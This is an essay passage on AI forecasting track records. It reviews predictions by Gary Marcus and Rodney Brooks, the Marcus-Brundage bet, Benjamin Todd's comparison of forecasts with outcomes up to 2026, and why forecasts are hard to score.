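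Marcus's remark about formal reasoning has proved less accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would solve open mathematical problems, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of them, and in his November essay on Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus called the result amazing. Sceptics' more formal forecasts have also predicted a slowdown too early. For example, the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons underestimated those of the next models.

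### Sceptical forecasts that held up

At the turn of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the coming year in *Review of past predictions*, sorted by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. These included predictions that AGI would not arrive, few if any radiologists would be replaced, agents would be "far from reliable" except perhaps in narrow uses, and models would continue to make things up.

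The last of these still holds. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so for only 4 percent in October, so developers can greatly reduce the problem but haven't eliminated it.

The most impressive prediction was one Marcus had labelled "low confidence". He wrote that 2025 might bring models that were good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. He had explained his reasoning in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, just after OpenAI announced o3. The company had shown o3 working only on mathematics, coding and puzzles, where developers can generate practice problems in advance, and he saw no evidence that it would work reliably on open-ended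 problems.

The first half of that forecast was accurate for 2025, when reasoning models advanced most where answers are easy to check. The second half was too pessimistic, because models also improved greatly on GDPval's professional tasks, which no program can grade.

Marcus also lists his mistakes. He had thought OpenAI might struggle to raise another large funding round, and concedes that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He was also wrong to suggest, with medium confidence, that the valuations of AI companies might start to fall in 2025.

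### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after he turns 95. This makes his record unusually complete. He predicted that each event would happen by a given year, would not happen before a given year, or would not happen in his lifetime. Many readers thought him very pessimistic in 2018, but by January 2026 he thought the predictions had held up well and had been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 9 percent.

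Brooks had also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from work already published. Language models fit this prediction, since the paper that introduced the transformer appeared in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

Many of Brooks's successes are predictions that something would happen no earlier than a given date, which can't fail if it never happens. His most doubtful score is for driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless service would pick up and drop off passengers at places of their choice in a major American city before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He does not count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they can't handle a situation. He puts such cases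 in a category he calls "hemming and hawing".

That distinction proved important on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first. So many cars sent requests at once that stationary cars blocked intersections. Still, most passengers would say that the service Brooks expected in 2032 had arrived eight years early. By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week.

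Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now counts services that use remote helpers, which makes his forecast easier to refute. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

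Brooks's record is good evidence that he understands how slowly machines spread through the physical world, but weaker evidence about language models, because few of his 2018 predictions were about them. He says that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same.

### Bets

People who bet on a prediction have to agree in advance on what would count as losing. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his expectations for AI. Marcus challenged him again in 2024, when an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, but Musk accepted neither challenge.

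Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, including these:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- writing legal briefs without inventing any cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for somebody who isn't an expert
- turning proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check
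- writing Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays, and making Nobel-quality discoveries

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91 percent. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance. The bet is still open. Since that forecast, AI has made great progress on code, unfamiliar games and formal proofs, but Brundage can't win unless it can also do at least one of the three tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries.

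In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years an image generator would correctly draw scenes such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Critics thought these systems could not identify which parts of a description belonged together. Alexander declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim when readers found his judging too generous. He won the bet in 2025.

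### Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened. He had a view to defend, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Readers had accused him of believing company hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that he had actually been too cautious, along with nearly everyone else:

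| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
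| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He also thinks the world has moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

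Todd was more bullish than most about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still far too low. He also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, though, predicting $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

These misses are not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, and Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That single misjudgment would make a forecaster underestimate progress on almost every line of the table. Most of the lines also measure performance on checkable tasks. The cautious forecasters did well on broader effects, since Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More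 Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

Some forecasts of AI test scores were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The survey's forecasts were too low for a test of computer use (60 percent against an actual 72.6) and a hacking test (62 against 82). These errors were in the same direction as Todd's but much smaller.

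His rule about company leaders would also have failed for an earlier generation. Some of the 2017 promises on Brooks's list were due within about two years. Tripling that time would have moved the deadlines to about 2023, but by Brooks's standard those promises were still unmet in 2026.

Earlier in 2026, Marcus reached nearly the opposite verdict to Todd's, writing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark". Both can be largely right, because AI did better on tests than most people expected, but nobody built the AGI that Musk had forecast for the end of 2025.

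### What a track record can settle

Many claims are too vague to score. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns on AI risk, as saying that humanity has "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to imagine what would prove him wrong. Other predictions are about what people will say, so they can come true however the technology develops. The same collection includes a forecast by the journalist Kevin Roose that a company will soon claim to have built AGI, and Brooks predicted in 2018 that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over.

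A correct prediction also counts for little if the other side would have made it too. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Outcome | Sceptic's probability | Enthusiast's probability | How strongly the outcome favours one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots still invent facts in a year | 98% | 92% | 1.07 to 1 for the sceptic |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem within two years | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 for the enthusiast |

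Sixteen independent correct predictions of the first kind would favour the sceptic by less than 3 to 1, so one surprise of the second kind would outweigh them all. Several of Marcus's high-confidence predictions were of the first kind, such as his prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue. Brooks's doubts about driverless cars deserve more credit, because in 2018 the people building the cars were promising the opposite.

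Forecasters can make their accuracy easier to judge by predicting both what AI will probably do and what it probably won't. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists five tasks that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. If AI does all ten, the forecasts were too cautious, and if it does only one or two, they were too bold. The State of AI Report, an annual review, scores all its own predictions. Of 69 from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its success rate is lower than Marcus's 16 out of 17, but its predictions are meant to be ones that could easily fail.

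Both sceptics and enthusiasts sometimes change what counts as success after a prediction is made. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, describes a long history of people saying that a test requires superintelligence and then being underwhelmed by the model that passes it. Their reaction is sometimes justified, because a test can turn out to measure less than its designers hoped. Enthusiasts, for their part, may stretch a term such as "driverless" to include cars with remote helpers. A change of definition is reasonable if the forecaster explains it and still records the original result.

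Even a perfect score would not settle the question of understanding. LeCun was wrong about what text a model could learn to produce about a pushed table, which counts against any theory that implied his prediction. But philosophers who follow Searle never predicted that models would get such questions wrong, so correct answers don't refute them. Similarly, the enthusiast Hinton misjudged how many radiologists hospitals would need, but his mistake has no bearing on whether the software understands what a tumour is.
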